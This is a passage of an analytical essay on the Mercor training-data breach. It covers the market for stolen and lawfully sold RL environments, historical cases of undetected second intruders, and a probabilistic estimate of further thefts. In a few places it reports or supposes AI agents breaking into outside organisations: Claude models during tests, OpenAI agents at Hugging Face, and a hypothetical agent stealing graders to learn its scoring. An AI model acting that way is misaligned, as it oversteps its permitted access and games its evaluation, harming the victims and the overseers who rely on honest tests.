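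Most of what the thieves listed was video interviews and identity documents, which would be of little use for training a model. A buyer hoping to find training material in the rest would have to buy the data to check, or trust a sample the seller picked.

Pay also reflects what the work cost to produce, and the work may be worth much less to an outside buyer. Some tasks will be too easy for current models. Others will lack their graders, or come with graders that only run on the vendor's servers. The tasks' difficulty will be matched to the client's model, which may be far stronger than the buyer's. A developer in a country with working courts also has to consider the legal risk if an employee discloses the purchase.

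A calculation with invented fractions shows how quickly these problems reduce the data's value. Suppose the copy contains $5.5 million worth of work, half the tasks are still hard enough, a third of those have working graders, and half of the remainder suit the buyer's model. The useful part is then worth about $460,000, less than half the asking price, and the buyer would still have to pay someone to sort through the files. With the same fractions, the buyer would break even only if the copy contained $12 million worth of work, or about 2 per cent of Mercor's yearly output.

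The few other prices on record are low. TeamPCP claimed in May to have compromised at least 3,800 of GitHub's code repositories. If the $95,000 deal covered all of them, Lapsus$ paid $25 for each. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, Lapsus$ also tried to sell 3 GB of data that it said came from AstraZeneca, found no buyer and gave the files away. A failed sale like this harms the victim because anyone can then get the data for free.

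These calculations all leave out the client's method. A buyer that already spends hundreds of millions on training might pay far more than $1 million for one good set of project instructions, and it could use them without copying any tasks.

### Lawful sales to Chinese developers

American commentators worry most about Chinese developers as buyers, and these developers already buy from American data vendors. The six largest spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes report summarised in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). That figure is uncertain because Forbes got it from two entrepreneurs, who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It covers all kinds of data labelling and doesn't give a separate amount for RL environments.

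ChinaTalk gives a similar total and names nine vendors with Chinese business, though its evidence is stronger for some than others. One of them, AfterQuery, reportedly earns half of its $100 million in annual revenue from China. ChinaTalk also saw data that it says shows Mercor sold RL environments for software engineering to Alibaba. Forbes had earlier described messages between Mercor and an Alibaba employee about purchases, but did not identify what Alibaba bought.

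Some of these customers reportedly buy the same products that OpenAI and Anthropic bought, because they know those products work. A bad environment wastes computing power, which Chinese developers are short of. According to a study cited by ChinaTalk, the model's attempts at tasks take up more than 70 per cent of the time spent on this stage of training. Developers save some of that time when they have fewer environments to test and discard.

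Buying data lawfully also compares well with buying stolen data. In September Mercor published a guide to training a version of Qwen, Alibaba's openly available model, on 1,928 tasks written by specialists. The model's success rate at the first attempt rose from 16 to 27 per cent on a separate test of 480 tasks. Mercor reported this result itself, and the guide doesn't mention a sale to Alibaba. That many tasks would cost between about $400,000 and $3.9 million at the $200 to $2,000 a task that Barber and Denain's interviewees quoted. For roughly what the thieves were asking, a developer could get tasks at the right difficulty, with working graders and vendor support when they break.

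ChinaTalk, citing Forbes, reports that 2 per cent of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 came from China. In December, founders of Micro1 and Scale AI publicly attacked Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients. According to RB.RU, a Russian business site that cites Forbes, Mercor's chief executive confirmed that the company has such clients, said they bring in less than 1 per cent of revenue, and denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

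Both percentages could be right if they cover different periods. The critics run or founded competing vendors, so they gain if American developers come to distrust Mercor, while Mercor has an incentive to make its Chinese business look small. Mercor also seems to want more Chinese business. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company plans to open an office in Asia to win clients, including Chinese model developers.

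### The case for state theft

Vendors' training data would be valuable to a thief, and similar thefts have happened before. Google announced in 2010 that an attack from China had stolen some of its intellectual property. In 2018 US prosecutors charged two men with breaking into companies that manage other firms' computer systems and then stealing from those companies' clients. Prosecutors said the men worked with China's Ministry of State Security. Breaking into a data vendor can likewise give an attacker access to many clients' data. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage over documents about the company's AI technology.

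Kannegieter predicts that developers just behind the leaders, especially in China, will "surely" try to get this kind of data, from Mercor or from later breaches. His main evidence is allegations of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic has accused Moonshot AI, MiniMax and DeepSeek of distilling Claude on a large scale, and OpenAI has raised similar concerns with a US congressional committee.

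If true, the allegations show that some companies will break a competitor's terms of use to catch up. But sending questions to a model that is open to customers is very different from breaking into a network, and the accused are companies, which may or may not have a state's help. Distillation also reduces the need to steal data, because a developer that can ask a leading American model for a thousand good slide decks has less use for someone else's slide-deck tasks.

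The lawful market further weakens the case, at least for ordinary training material. Kannegieter wrote in April, months before the reports on the market's size. If the six Chinese developers spend $500 million a year in that market, they spend the thieves' asking price in less than a day. Theft would save them little money, and a proven theft could lead Congress to ban the sales they depend on. An intelligence service may still steal data that a company would rather buy, because it answers to different people and has its own purposes.

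No public evidence ties a state to the Mercor breach. The suspicions about North Korean workers concern people who got jobs under false names from 2024 onwards, and nobody has linked those workers to the March 2026 intrusion. From what is publicly known, the intrusion looks like the work of criminals, because the hostile code was scattered widely and an offer of sale followed within a week. But a careful spy would leave no public evidence, so its absence is only weak evidence that no state was involved.

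### What is left to steal

A state or a rival that can buy ordinary tasks would still want what vendors can't or won't sell.

Exclusive sets are the obvious example, and because exclusivity is expensive, American developers presumably reserve it for the environments they think matter most. Vendors may also refuse to sell material in fields such as cyberattack or biology to foreign customers. EconoTimes notes that ChinaTalk described the risk of such sales but did not establish that any had taken place.

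Methods are harder to buy than tasks because they belong to the client. Some knowledge of them still gets out through the vendor's staff. According to ChinaTalk, Surge AI's website advertises environments "built by the same experts" as its work for leading developers. But an expert's memory can't replace the full project instructions, with every revision and the reasons for it.

The lawful market for training data probably makes purchasing plans more valuable. If a Chinese developer can buy most products, the hard part is knowing which ones are good. A stolen list of what Anthropic ordered, rejected and ordered again would show which ones are good, and the developer could then buy them openly. Its training data would contain no stolen files for anyone to find.

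Contractor records have no lawful market of this kind, so a state that wanted to use them to choose people to recruit would have to steal them. An outsider judging whether a breach would interest an intelligence service therefore has reason to ask about project trackers, chat channels and identity files before datasets.

### AI agents as unintended intruders

An AI agent in training or under test could also conceivably break into a data vendor, without any person intending it, to find out how its answers will be scored. Vendors store graders and rubrics for several developers at once. The agent would not demand a ransom or offer the files for sale, but copies could end up in the logs of the developer running it, which might be a competitor of the client whose files were taken. There is no sign that this happened at Mercor.

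## What past cases show about a second intruder

Mercor has reported one intrusion. A second intruder who also took data from Mercor would be easy to miss if they did not want a ransom. Investigators have found additional intruders at other organisations, sometimes within weeks and sometimes after years.

### A currency miner and two state groups

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2022* describes an investigation into a seemingly minor break-in, in which criminals had installed a cryptocurrency miner on a client's Microsoft Exchange email server. Mandiant, the security firm that later investigated Mercor's breach, first focused on ProxyLogon, an Exchange flaw made public in 2021. The criminals had instead used an older flaw, known since February 2020.

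The server's logs showed that two other groups had already used the older flaw. A group that Mandiant calls UNC3016 broke in in February 2020, shortly after working attack code appeared online. It reached more than 30 computers and copied sensitive data. APT41, which spies for the Chinese state and also steals for profit, followed in June. Mandiant considers both groups state-backed. ProxyLogon became public in March 2021, so UNC3016's break-in had gone unnoticed for at least a year and APT41's for at least eight months.

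Both groups had left little evidence on the server. UNC3016 hid some of its commands in a part of web traffic that few companies log. APT41 had deleted files, but Mandiant rebuilt three of them from 638 hostile requests in the logs. The client had kept those logs for more than ten times the 2020 median dwell time of 24 days. With only 90 days of logs, Mandiant would probably have found the miner without learning how or when either espionage group got in.

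Mandiant removed all three groups. It warned against crediting the miner with exposing the spies, because that would overlook the work involved. The miner gave investigators a reason to look, but they could easily have stopped once they had explained the miner's presence.

### Intruders who survived a clean-up

In March 2014 a government security team warned the US Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal staff, that someone was copying data from its network. The office watched the intruder for about two months to learn what they were after, then shut them out on 27 May. It had missed a second intruder, who logged in on 7 May with a contractor's credentials and planted a separate backdoor, according to a 2016 report by the staff of a House of Representatives committee.

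The clean-up removed the first intruder's tools but left the second intruder's backdoor in place. That intruder stayed for eleven months and took the background-check records whose theft the office disclosed in 2015. The office discovered the intrusion that April, after noticing traffic to a web address that looked official but did not belong to the office. The committee's staff thought the two intrusions were probably connected and possibly coordinated, so both intruders may have worked for the same government.

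Investigators discovered an older break-in at the Democratic National Committee because of a newer one. Staff noticed unusual activity in spring 2016 and hired the security firm CrowdStrike, which found two Russian hacking groups. One had arrived that April and the other in the summer of 2015. The FBI had called the committee about the earlier group in September 2015, but the committee's technician had not found the intruders. CrowdStrike saw no sign that the groups were cooperating, and they had separately stolen the same passwords.

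CrowdStrike tried to remove both groups in June. But according to a July 2018 US indictment, a program belonging to the group that arrived in April stayed on the network until about October. A victim can therefore announce in good faith that it has shut out an intruder and be wrong, even with a capable firm's help.

### Several groups using one weakness

A March 2023 advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA describes a federal agency's web server that at least two groups had entered through the same 2019 flaw. One was active there from August 2021 and the other from August 2022. The agency's scanner could recognise the flaw but did not check the folder that held the faulty software. Investigators began to identify traces of the intrusions in November 2022, about 15 months after the earlier group's first known activity.

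Attention to one attack can also expose an unrelated one. In December 2020 the security company FireEye, which then owned Mandiant, revealed that someone had tampered with updates to Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds. FireEye Mandiant's *M-Trends 2021* (2021) attributes the tampering to a suspected state group. Researchers examining Orion files for this attack found another malicious program, Supernova, which Microsoft judged to be probably the work of a different attacker. An intruder had to break into each victim's Orion server to install Supernova, which was not delivered through the updates.

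CISA later described an organisation where the intruder behind Supernova connected to the network from at least March 2020 until February 2021, two months after the tampered updates became public. Although both attacks involved the same product, a given customer did not necessarily suffer both.

In July 2025, Microsoft named three groups based in China that were using new flaws in SharePoint, its document-sharing software, to attack servers that companies ran themselves. It described two as state spies, while the third installed ransomware. This shows how quickly groups with different aims can use the same flaw but, like the previous case, it doesn't show that they broke into the same servers. According to SecurityWeek, one of these flaws was among the three that attackers in Mandiant's 2025 cases most often used to break in.

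Some of the SharePoint attackers also copied the secret keys a server uses to check that data is its own. If a victim fixed the flaw but kept the old keys, the attackers could get back in, and so could anyone they had given the keys to.

### Yahoo's successive disclosures

Yahoo relied on outsiders to find one theft and took more than four years to learn its full extent. In the summer of 2016, a hacker claimed to have Yahoo users' data. Yahoo could not confirm the claim but stepped up a wider review of its security. In September, it announced that an intruder it believed to be state-sponsored had stolen data from at least 500 million accounts in late 2014.

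In November 2016, law enforcement gave Yahoo files that a third party said contained Yahoo user data. The files led Yahoo to discover a theft from August 2013 that was even larger than the 2014 one. Yahoo announced in December 2016 that the 2013 theft had affected more than a billion accounts, and in October 2017 it raised the figure to all three billion. Yahoo thought the two thefts were probably separate, and as of December 2016 it had not identified the break-in behind the 2013 theft.

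Yahoo learned of the 2013 theft because a copy of the data was circulating. An AI developer that bought stolen rubrics and used them only in its own training would leave no circulating copy for the police to find.

### LiteLLM's October compromise

LiteLLM, the library linked to Mercor's March breach, was compromised again seven months later. On 21 October 2026, its release system built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0, according to LiteLLM (2026). The malicious code stole credentials and loaded tools for running commands remotely. It also reached the registries that distribute LiteLLM's packaged server, whose users the March attack had not affected. The October attack did not affect customers with the private enterprise release.

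After the March attack, LiteLLM built a new release system with isolated environments and stronger checks. By the company's account, the October attacker had to get past several independent controls. LiteLLM's own system signed the malicious version, so checking the signature would not have warned customers. LiteLLM does not name the attacker in its summaries, so it may have been the March group returning or a newcomer who found another way in.

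LiteLLM published updates on the day of the attack and later found that some of the assumptions in them were wrong. It issued a corrected account on 23 October, two days after the attack, and left the original text online. This is a good reason to treat any company's first description of a breach as provisional, including a statement that attackers had only one way in.

Another LiteLLM incident report, dated 18 March 2026, describes a bug that involved no attacker. Under certain settings, the software could copy access keys in plain text into usage logs, where administrators and some other staff could read them. A company whose key was misused that spring might therefore have lost it through its logs rather than through the tampered LiteLLM library, which attackers published six days after the report. An investigator who found the tampered version and looked no further could have left the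 leak in the logs open.

A data vendor that replaced all its keys after March and kept using LiteLLM could have lost the new keys in October. None of the accounts discussed here links Mercor to the October version.

### How often investigators find more than one group

These cases are famous partly because someone found an extra intruder or a further attack, so they are not evidence of how common second intruders are. For several years Mandiant published the closest figure to a rate, the share of its investigations that found more than one group in the victim's systems. The table combines its annual reports. The last column includes victims who learned of the intrusion from the attacker.

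| Year of investigation | More than one group present | Median dwell time | Victims who learned from someone outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 15% | 56 days | 53% |
| 2020 | 29% | 24 days | 41% |
| 2021 | 25% | 21 days | 47% |
| 2022 | 27% | 16 days | 63% |
| 2023 | 17% | 10 days | 54% |
| 2024 | No figure found | 11 days | 57% |
| 2025 | No figure found | 14 days | 48% |

The years are approximate because the 2020 figures run from October 2019 to September 2020 and the 2021 figures cover 15 months. In the 2022 edition of *M-Trends*, Mandiant expected the share with more than one group to keep growing. *M-Trends 2023* (2023) called the trend "volatile", and the share then fell to 17 per cent.

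Mandiant's *M-Trends 2024 Special Report* (2024) suggests that the fall probably reflects how many of the attacks Mandiant investigated used zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker does not yet know about. That would make sense if only one group knew of a given flaw, because other groups could not use it to break in. Once attack code is public, as it was for the Exchange flaw, anyone can use the flaw to break in.

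The share is not a direct measure of the chance of a second intruder, because it includes groups that work together, such as a criminal who breaks in and a ransomware gang that takes over. Mandiant also counts groups that may not have stolen anything. It identified data theft in only 37 per cent of all its 2023 cases.

Mandiant's method of counting groups also adds some uncertainty. Mandiant gives each new cluster of activity its own label and merges labels if later evidence points to the same people. It merged 185 groups into others in the 2021 period alone, so some victims counted as having two groups may have had only one. But investigators also miss some intruders, which makes the published share too low.

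### Who is in Mandiant's sample

These figures cover only intrusions that somebody noticed and Mandiant investigated. They exclude intrusions that nobody discovered, and the quietest spies probably carried out many of those. The dwell times therefore measure how long discovered intruders went unnoticed, and cannot show how long the average intruder stays.

This matters less for the share of cases with more than one group when someone is judging a reported breach. Mercor, like the companies in the sample, had discovered an intruder and hired Mandiant. But companies that hire Mandiant probably have more serious breaches than most, and more data that several groups would want.

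The mix of clients also changes from year to year. Government bodies made up 25 per cent of investigations in 2022, up from 9 per cent in 2021, mainly because of Mandiant's work in Ukraine. A change in the share with more than one group may therefore reflect who asked for help. Mandiant also sells protection against the threats it counts, so it has a reason to stress them, though it did publish the fall in 2023.

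### Time before discovery

Intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days in 2025, but the time varied widely by type of intruder. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans working under false identities, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden backdoor that intruders install on equipment with little monitoring, averaged 393 days. Extortion groups lower the overall median because they have to announce themselves to get paid.

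Mandiant reports that 52 per cent of victims in 2025 first found evidence of the intrusion themselves, 34 per cent heard from an outside party other than the attacker, and 14 per cent heard from the attacker. The attacker told the victim in 44 per cent of ransomware cases. A vendor would have to find the evidence itself or hear from a third party to learn of a thief who wanted only its training material.

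Whether an investigation can find a second intruder often depends on old logs. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, warns that companies that keep logs for the usual 90 days cannot see how a long-term intruder got in or everything they did. Suppose a vendor discovers an extortion group at the end of March and investigators secure the logs on 1 April. Ninety days of logs would go back to 1 January, which would cover all of a six-day break-in like the one at Mercor, but would not show a spy getting in the previous autumn.

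Investigators might find unfamiliar logins or downloads in recent logs if the spy was still active, but they might find nothing if the spy had copied the rubrics in November and left. They could then truthfully report no evidence of another intruder. Mercor has not published how long it kept its logs, so an outsider cannot tell how much such a finding would mean.

### Why intrusions cluster

A weakness that lets one intruder into a company may let in another, so two break-ins at the same company are often not independent. Anyone can exploit a publicly known flaw until the victim fixes it. At Mandiant's client, three groups with different aims got in through the same flaw in the same server without needing one another's help.

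Intruders also pass stolen access to other criminals. Kutscher writes that attackers got in through someone else's earlier break-in in 10 per cent of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, and in 30 per cent of the ransomware cases. The ransomware share had doubled in a year. Intruders now often work directly with a partner instead of looking for a buyer. The median time before the partner had access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

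A handover like that gives two groups access to the victim's systems, but they may carry out a single theft together. The risk of a separate theft is greater when a seller gives the same login to several buyers or keeps using it. Mandiant also describes indiscriminate attacks that ended with criminals selling access to someone who wanted that particular victim. A gang with no interest in AI could therefore break into a data vendor and sell the access to someone who wants its training data.

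Poor monitoring adds to the clustering, since a company that fails to detect one intruder will probably miss others who use the same route. The federal agency whose scanner skipped a folder missed two groups as a result. Valuable data also adds to the clustering. Mandiant found that some victims had attracted several groups independently, and a vendor holding secrets from several leading AI developers could too.

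A victim that investigates one break-in thoroughly can also remove intruders it did not know about if it replaces every password and key, repairs its software and searches all its computers for hostile programs. Better monitoring afterwards makes a new break-in easier to spot. An extortion group that announces itself can therefore end a secret theft that would otherwise have gone on for months, although the thief keeps any files already copied.

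A victim's chance of finding a second intruder depends on how widely it searches. Mandiant's client got rid of three groups because investigators looked beyond the miner. The Office of Personnel Management concentrated on the intruder it knew about and left another in place.

### How far the cases apply to a young data vendor

The older cases mostly involve organisations that foreign spies had wanted to enter for years. Several of the victims ran their own email or web servers, with flaws that went unfixed for months or longer. A vendor founded in 2023 probably rents most of its systems from cloud companies, which fix much of the underlying software. The rates from 2020 to 2022, when attacks on Exchange servers were common, may therefore overstate the risk at such a vendor.

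A vendor's weak points are more likely to be logins and connections between services. Kutscher describes attackers who break into a supplier of online software, steal the keys it holds and use them to enter its customers' systems. A vendor whose projects run on several chat, table and document services depends on the security of each supplier. It also depends on the security of thousands of contractors' home computers, which it may not be able to search after a breach.

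The chance of a second intruder depends partly on how the first one got in. Many people could have read Scale AI's open documents without knowing about one another. The keys stolen through LiteLLM in March went to one group, TeamPCP, so another intruder using them at Mercor would most likely have had to get them from TeamPCP or one of its partners.

A second intruder could also be someone working under a false identity. Searches for hostile programs are badly suited to finding such people, because they log in with accounts the vendor gave them and do real work. If former Mercor employees were right about the North Korean operatives, the company may still have had some working for it when the intruder arrived in March. Insiders accounted for only about 1 per cent of Mandiant's cases in 2021 and 2022, but companies hire Mandiant mainly to investigate break-ins, so it will see few insider cases.

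Mercor chose Mandiant to investigate, which counts in its favour because Mandiant has repeatedly found additional groups of intruders at other clients. But Mandiant's findings at Mercor are not public. The letter to contractors gives one period of access, though it would not have had to mention an intruder who took only rubrics.

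## Estimating the chance that the reported breach is not the only one

About a week after the Mercor breach became public, Kannegieter suggested in a footnote that it might not be the company's only breach. Kannegieter, a law student who had worked at a machine-learning start-up, called the point "speculative as an outsider".

Many kinds of thieves would want the files, but it is harder to say whether a second one got them. Past cases show that a company can have more than one intruder. Estimating the chance for a particular vendor also requires knowing how often thieves get into such companies without revealing it, how a known breach changes that rate, and how likely it is that the public would have heard about a second theft by now. None of these figures is public, but an outsider can try rough values for each and see which ones change the answer.

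### Defining the question

An estimate of the chance that the reported breach is not the only one is meaningful only if it names the vendor, the period and the kind of data. With dozens of vendors and tens of thousands of contractors, at least one vendor has almost certainly lost some data to someone nobody has reported, but knowing that doesn't help anyone make a decision. A much narrower question is whether someone other than the March intruder copied RL environments from Mercor in the first half of 2026.

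The estimate also has to distinguish a single theft involving two groups from two separate thefts. If TeamPCP collected Mercor's keys and Lapsus$ used them to copy files, that was one theft. If someone else later bought the same keys and copied files, that would be a second. SecurityWeek reported that the Lapsus$ listing offered credentials, keys and secrets along with the personal data, so the reported breach could have led to another unless Mercor replaced every key in time.

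The example below estimates the chance that a second intruder copied any confidential data from the same vendor in the same year as the reported breach.

### A worked example

All the inputs here are illustrative. The example uses 4,000 data vendors, far more than exist, so that the results come out in whole numbers. Each vendor faces two possible intrusions in a year, a loud one by an extortion group that announces itself and a quiet one by someone who wants nobody to know. Half the vendors have weak security and a 30 per cent chance of each intrusion. The other half have strong security and a 5 per cent chance of each. Among vendors with the same level of security, one intrusion does not change the chance of the other.

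Before any breach is reported, 600 of the 2,000 weak vendors and 100 of the 2,000 strong ones have an undetected intruder. That is 700 out of 4,000, or 17.5 per cent.

Then one vendor reports a loud intrusion. Again, 600 weak vendors and 100 strong ones have had one, so the probability that this vendor is weak is 600 in 700, or 86 per cent. Of these vendors, 180 of the weak ones and 5 of the strong ones also have a quiet intruder, so the chance that this vendor has a second intruder is now 185 in 700, or 26.4 per cent.

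In this example, the loud intruder did not help the quiet one. News of the loud intrusion raises the chance of a quiet one only because it is evidence that the vendor's security is weak, so the size of the rise depends on how much vendors differ. If every vendor had a 17.5 per cent chance of each intrusion, the news would not change the estimate. If half the vendors were weak, with a 34 per cent chance of each intrusion, and half were strong, with a 1 per cent chance, the estimate would rise from 17.5 to 33 per cent.

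The Mercor breach is weaker evidence of poor security than a break-in through an old, unpatched server would be. Hackread's *AI Firm Mercor Confirms Breach as Hackers Claim 4TB of Stolen Data* reports an estimate by the security firm Wiz that about 36 per cent of cloud environments contain LiteLLM, so many careful companies could also have installed the tampered version. But the intruder then had access for up to six days and downloaded data, which suggests that Mercor's monitoring was weak. The chance of another breach is also higher because stolen keys may have changed hands, in which case the two intrusions would not be independent.

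### How much silence should reassure

Nobody has publicly reported a second intruder at Mercor. How reassuring this is depends on q, the chance that an investigation would find a second intruder if there was one, and r, the chance that such a finding would become public.

If investigators find a second intruder with probability q = 0.6, and a finding becomes public with probability r = 0.3, they find the second intruder at 111 of the 185 vendors that had one, and about 33 of those findings become public. An observer who has heard of no second intruder at a vendor knows it is not one of those 33. Of the remaining 667 vendors, about 152 had a second intruder, so the chance is 22.8 per cent. If r is 0.9 instead, about 100 findings become public and the chance falls to 14.2 per cent.

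The general formula is p(1 − qr)/(1 − pqr), where p is the chance of a second intruder before taking the silence into account. The numerator is the chance that there was a second intruder and the public heard nothing. The denominator is the chance that the public heard nothing, whether or not there was a second intruder. This assumes there are no false reports of a second intruder.

| Chance that investigators find the second intruder (q) | If 30% of findings become public | If 90% of findings become public |
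|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (a stealthy spy) | 25.8% | 24.6% |
| 0.6 | 22.8% | 14.2% |
| 0.9 (a careless thief) | 20.8% | 6.4% |

Even when a vendor is very open, its silence about other breaches lowers the chance of a stealthy spy only from 26.4 to 24.6 per cent, because the vendor can publish only what its investigators find.

#### Evidence about detection

Most figures on detection leave out intrusions that nobody noticed. A rare exception came in July 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during tests that mistakenly gave the models internet access. Two of the three had not noticed until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third, according to Reuters' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026). Three cases are a very small sample, and they concern everyday monitoring. Investigators who already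 know about one break-in search much harder, so q should be higher than these cases suggest.

Theft is also harder to spot when it resembles normal work. In March 2026 someone stole an access key from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and used about $600,000 of credits with an AI provider over three weeks. Xakep's *Хакеры похитили у METR ключ API* (2026) reports that METR did not notice at once because its own tests use so many credits. A large download at a data vendor could look equally ordinary if staff send large datasets to clients every day.

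A vendor could measure q by paying testers to break in quietly and record what they did. If investigators found six of ten separate intrusions, q would be about 0.6 for intrusions of that kind. Something similar happened at Anthropic when Cathedral, a security start-up, broke in under a programme that pays outsiders to report flaws. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged "some" of the activity before Cathedral reported it, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of not disclosing everything it had done. Measuring q this way requires a complete record from the testers. A spy who can take a year may also be much harder to detect than testers who want to finish quickly.

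#### Evidence about disclosure

According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, Mercor was the first organisation to acknowledge publicly that TeamPCP's campaign had hit it. Mercor confirmed its breach on 31 March, only a week after the attack on LiteLLM, so other companies' silence at that point was no sign that they had escaped. Kannegieter's footnote dates from the same period, when Mercor's investigation had barely started.

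Later disclosures can also change an incident's known dates. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. In September, an independent researcher reported that the agents had taken over two users' accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May (Reuters, *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weakness 2 months before hack*, 2026). OpenAI said it had already disclosed the May event. Researchers told Reuters that the probing appeared to go beyond OpenAI's description, though they found no evidence that it had led to a breach. Reuters also reported that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties had reported them.

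Irregular, a company that runs security tests of AI models, was involved in the tests behind incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A spokesperson declined to say whether other clients had had the same problem, citing its continuing investigation (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). A cautious company might give that answer whether or not there were more cases, so it should hardly change anyone's estimate.

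Mercor can no longer give that reason, because it finished its investigation in June. It called the investigation "robust and comprehensive" but did not say that the March intrusion was the only one. Some companies do say this, including one that wrote in a *Notice of Data Security Incident*, published by California's attorney general, that its investigation had found "an isolated incident" in which an employee gave information to an impostor in May 2026. Mercor's omission is only weak evidence of another breach, since lawyers tend to leave out reassurances that the law does not require and that might later prove false.

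r also depends on who would learn of the breach. Mercor says it gave each customer the findings relevant to that customer. If the second intruder took a client's data, r may therefore be close to 1 for that client, so hearing nothing should reassure the client more than it reassures a journalist. If the intruder took only a rival's rubrics, both the client and the journalist might never hear of it. A vendor generally has no legal duty to announce such a loss, so r is probably lowest for the thefts that matter most to developers.

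### Risk across several vendors

A client that buys from nine vendors is more likely to suffer a quiet theft than a client that buys from one. Suppose each vendor has a 10 per cent chance of a quiet theft in a year. If the nine are independent, the chance that they all avoid one is 0.9⁹, or about 39 per cent, so the chance that at least one of them loses data is about 61 per cent.

Vendors' risks are linked, though, because they use many of the same libraries and cloud services, and a contractor who works for three vendors can lose all three logins to one infected laptop. Attackers may also coordinate their choice of victims. Biometric Update reports that TeamPCP publicly said it planned to work with ransomware and extortion groups against the organisations its campaign had affected. A single supplier can also be the source of incidents at several companies. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David,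 2026) reports that Uber, Cursor and Notion all traced their own incidents to Fireworks.

If each vendor's total risk stays the same, shared causes make it less likely that at least one vendor loses data, but much more likely that many do at once. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year of a shared event, such as a tampered library, that causes all nine vendors to lose data. In years without one, each vendor has a 5.3 per cent chance of a separate theft. Each vendor's total risk is still about 10 per cent, but the chance that at least one loses data falls from 61 to 42 per cent. The chance that all nine lose data in the same year rises from one in a billion to just over 5 per cent.

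For a client, this weakens the usual argument for spreading work among vendors. It also means a theft at one vendor is evidence about whether the others have been breached. If the thief got in through shared software, the client should raise its estimate of the chance of a breach at every vendor that uses that software, including those that have reported nothing.

### Ranking the evidence

How far a piece of evidence should move the estimate depends on how much more or less likely that evidence is with a second intruder than without one. In the worked example, the odds of a second intruder after the first report are 185 to 515, a chance of 26 per cent. Evidence that is ten times as likely with a second intruder raises the odds to 1,850 to 515, a chance of 78 per cent. Evidence that is only 1.2 times as likely raises the chance from 26 to 30 per cent. Evidence that is three times as likely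 without a second intruder lowers it from 26 to 11 per cent.

The table ranks the evidence an outsider might get, with the most informative first. The order is a judgement.

| Evidence | Effect on the estimate | What is public about Mercor |
|---|---|---|
| Copies for sale that the reported intruder could not have taken | Large rise | No report of any |
| A later notice with a new date, route or kind of data | Large rise | One letter, with one period of access |
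| The scope and dates of the investigation | Large fall if investigators searched every system over a long period, almost none if they followed only the reported route | Neither |
| How long the vendor kept its logs | Decides how much a clean result is worth | Nothing |
| A named investigator | Small fall | Mandiant and Latacora |
| Clients leaving or returning | Small, in either direction | Meta paused its work and reportedly left; Mercor says its work with other developers grew |

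#### Unexplained copies

A copy is most informative when its date or origin doesn't fit the reported breach. If someone offered a Mercor file created on 10 April, an intruder whose access ended on 30 March could not have taken it. That would mean either that there was a second intruder or that Mercor had not shut out the first.

A collection that keeps growing is even stronger evidence of continuing access. In September 2026 Techdirt's *data breach* page described a site offering 153 million scans of driving licences from an identity-checking company. The site added another 400,000 on the day the breach became public, which a single earlier theft could not explain.

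A new seller is much weaker evidence of another breach, because stolen files can change hands. Hackread noted that Mercor's listing had disappeared from the Lapsus$ site. The group may have found a buyer. If that buyer resold the files, there would be a second seller but still only one known theft.

Similar tasks at a rival developer are even weaker evidence of another breach, because the rival may have bought them lawfully. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk, summarising a Forbes report, says that Mercor has hired an engagement manager for its Chinese customers. Before inferring a breach, an observer would have to rule out both a lawful sale and a contractor selling the same work twice.

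#### Notices and investigations

A later notice is strong evidence because the company or its client usually has access to the records. Fireworks at first said it had no evidence that anyone had accessed personal information, but Uber's later notices showed that the intruder had read drivers' licence data. Lawsuits can also reveal new dates. Contractors had filed at least seven proposed class actions against Mercor by 23 April, according to PYMNTS. An observer who made an estimate in June should therefore revise it when new filings appear.

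METR's disclosure is a useful comparison because it covers more than one incident. Besides the stolen key, METR described a second campaign in May, in which attackers scanned its systems and sent fake emails to staff, apparently without getting in. It also admitted that a public web page had let visitors query unpublished test results until an outside researcher reported the flaw. Readers can see that METR looked beyond the first incident, although they still have to trust its account. In its letter, Mercor described a single intrusion and did not say how far back investigators looked.

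Mandiant's involvement is weaker evidence about whether there were other breaches. The firm has the skill to find a second intruder, but a client can hire it to answer a narrow question, and it can search only the logs that the client kept. The Next Web reported that OpenAI was also investigating, which helps a little because a developer may recognise its own material elsewhere without seeing Mercor's logs.

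Both commercial reasons and security findings affect whether clients keep a vendor, so their decisions are weak evidence about whether there was a second intruder. This applies to Meta's reported departure and to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which Dina still listed as Mercor customers in July.

#### The size of the theft

Some people take the size of the Mercor theft as evidence of several break-ins. *Anatomy of Mercor's Data Breach*, an anonymous analysis based on samples and claims from the thieves, argues that copying 4 TB would have taken days or weeks. The tampered LiteLLM versions were available for only about 40 minutes, so the analysis suggests that Mercor may already have been compromised in some other way.

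The intruder spent up to six days inside Mercor, which the argument confuses with the time when programmers could download the library. Copying 4 TB in six days takes an average speed of about 62 megabits a second. Many home internet connections can manage that, and cloud storage is usually far faster. A single intruder could have copied the claimed amount of data, so its size should not raise the estimated chance of another breach.

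### Estimating how many intrusions nobody found

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a pond by catching some, marking them and putting them back. They then make a second catch and count how many of those fish have marks. The same method, called capture-recapture, can estimate how many breaches two separate searches have both missed.

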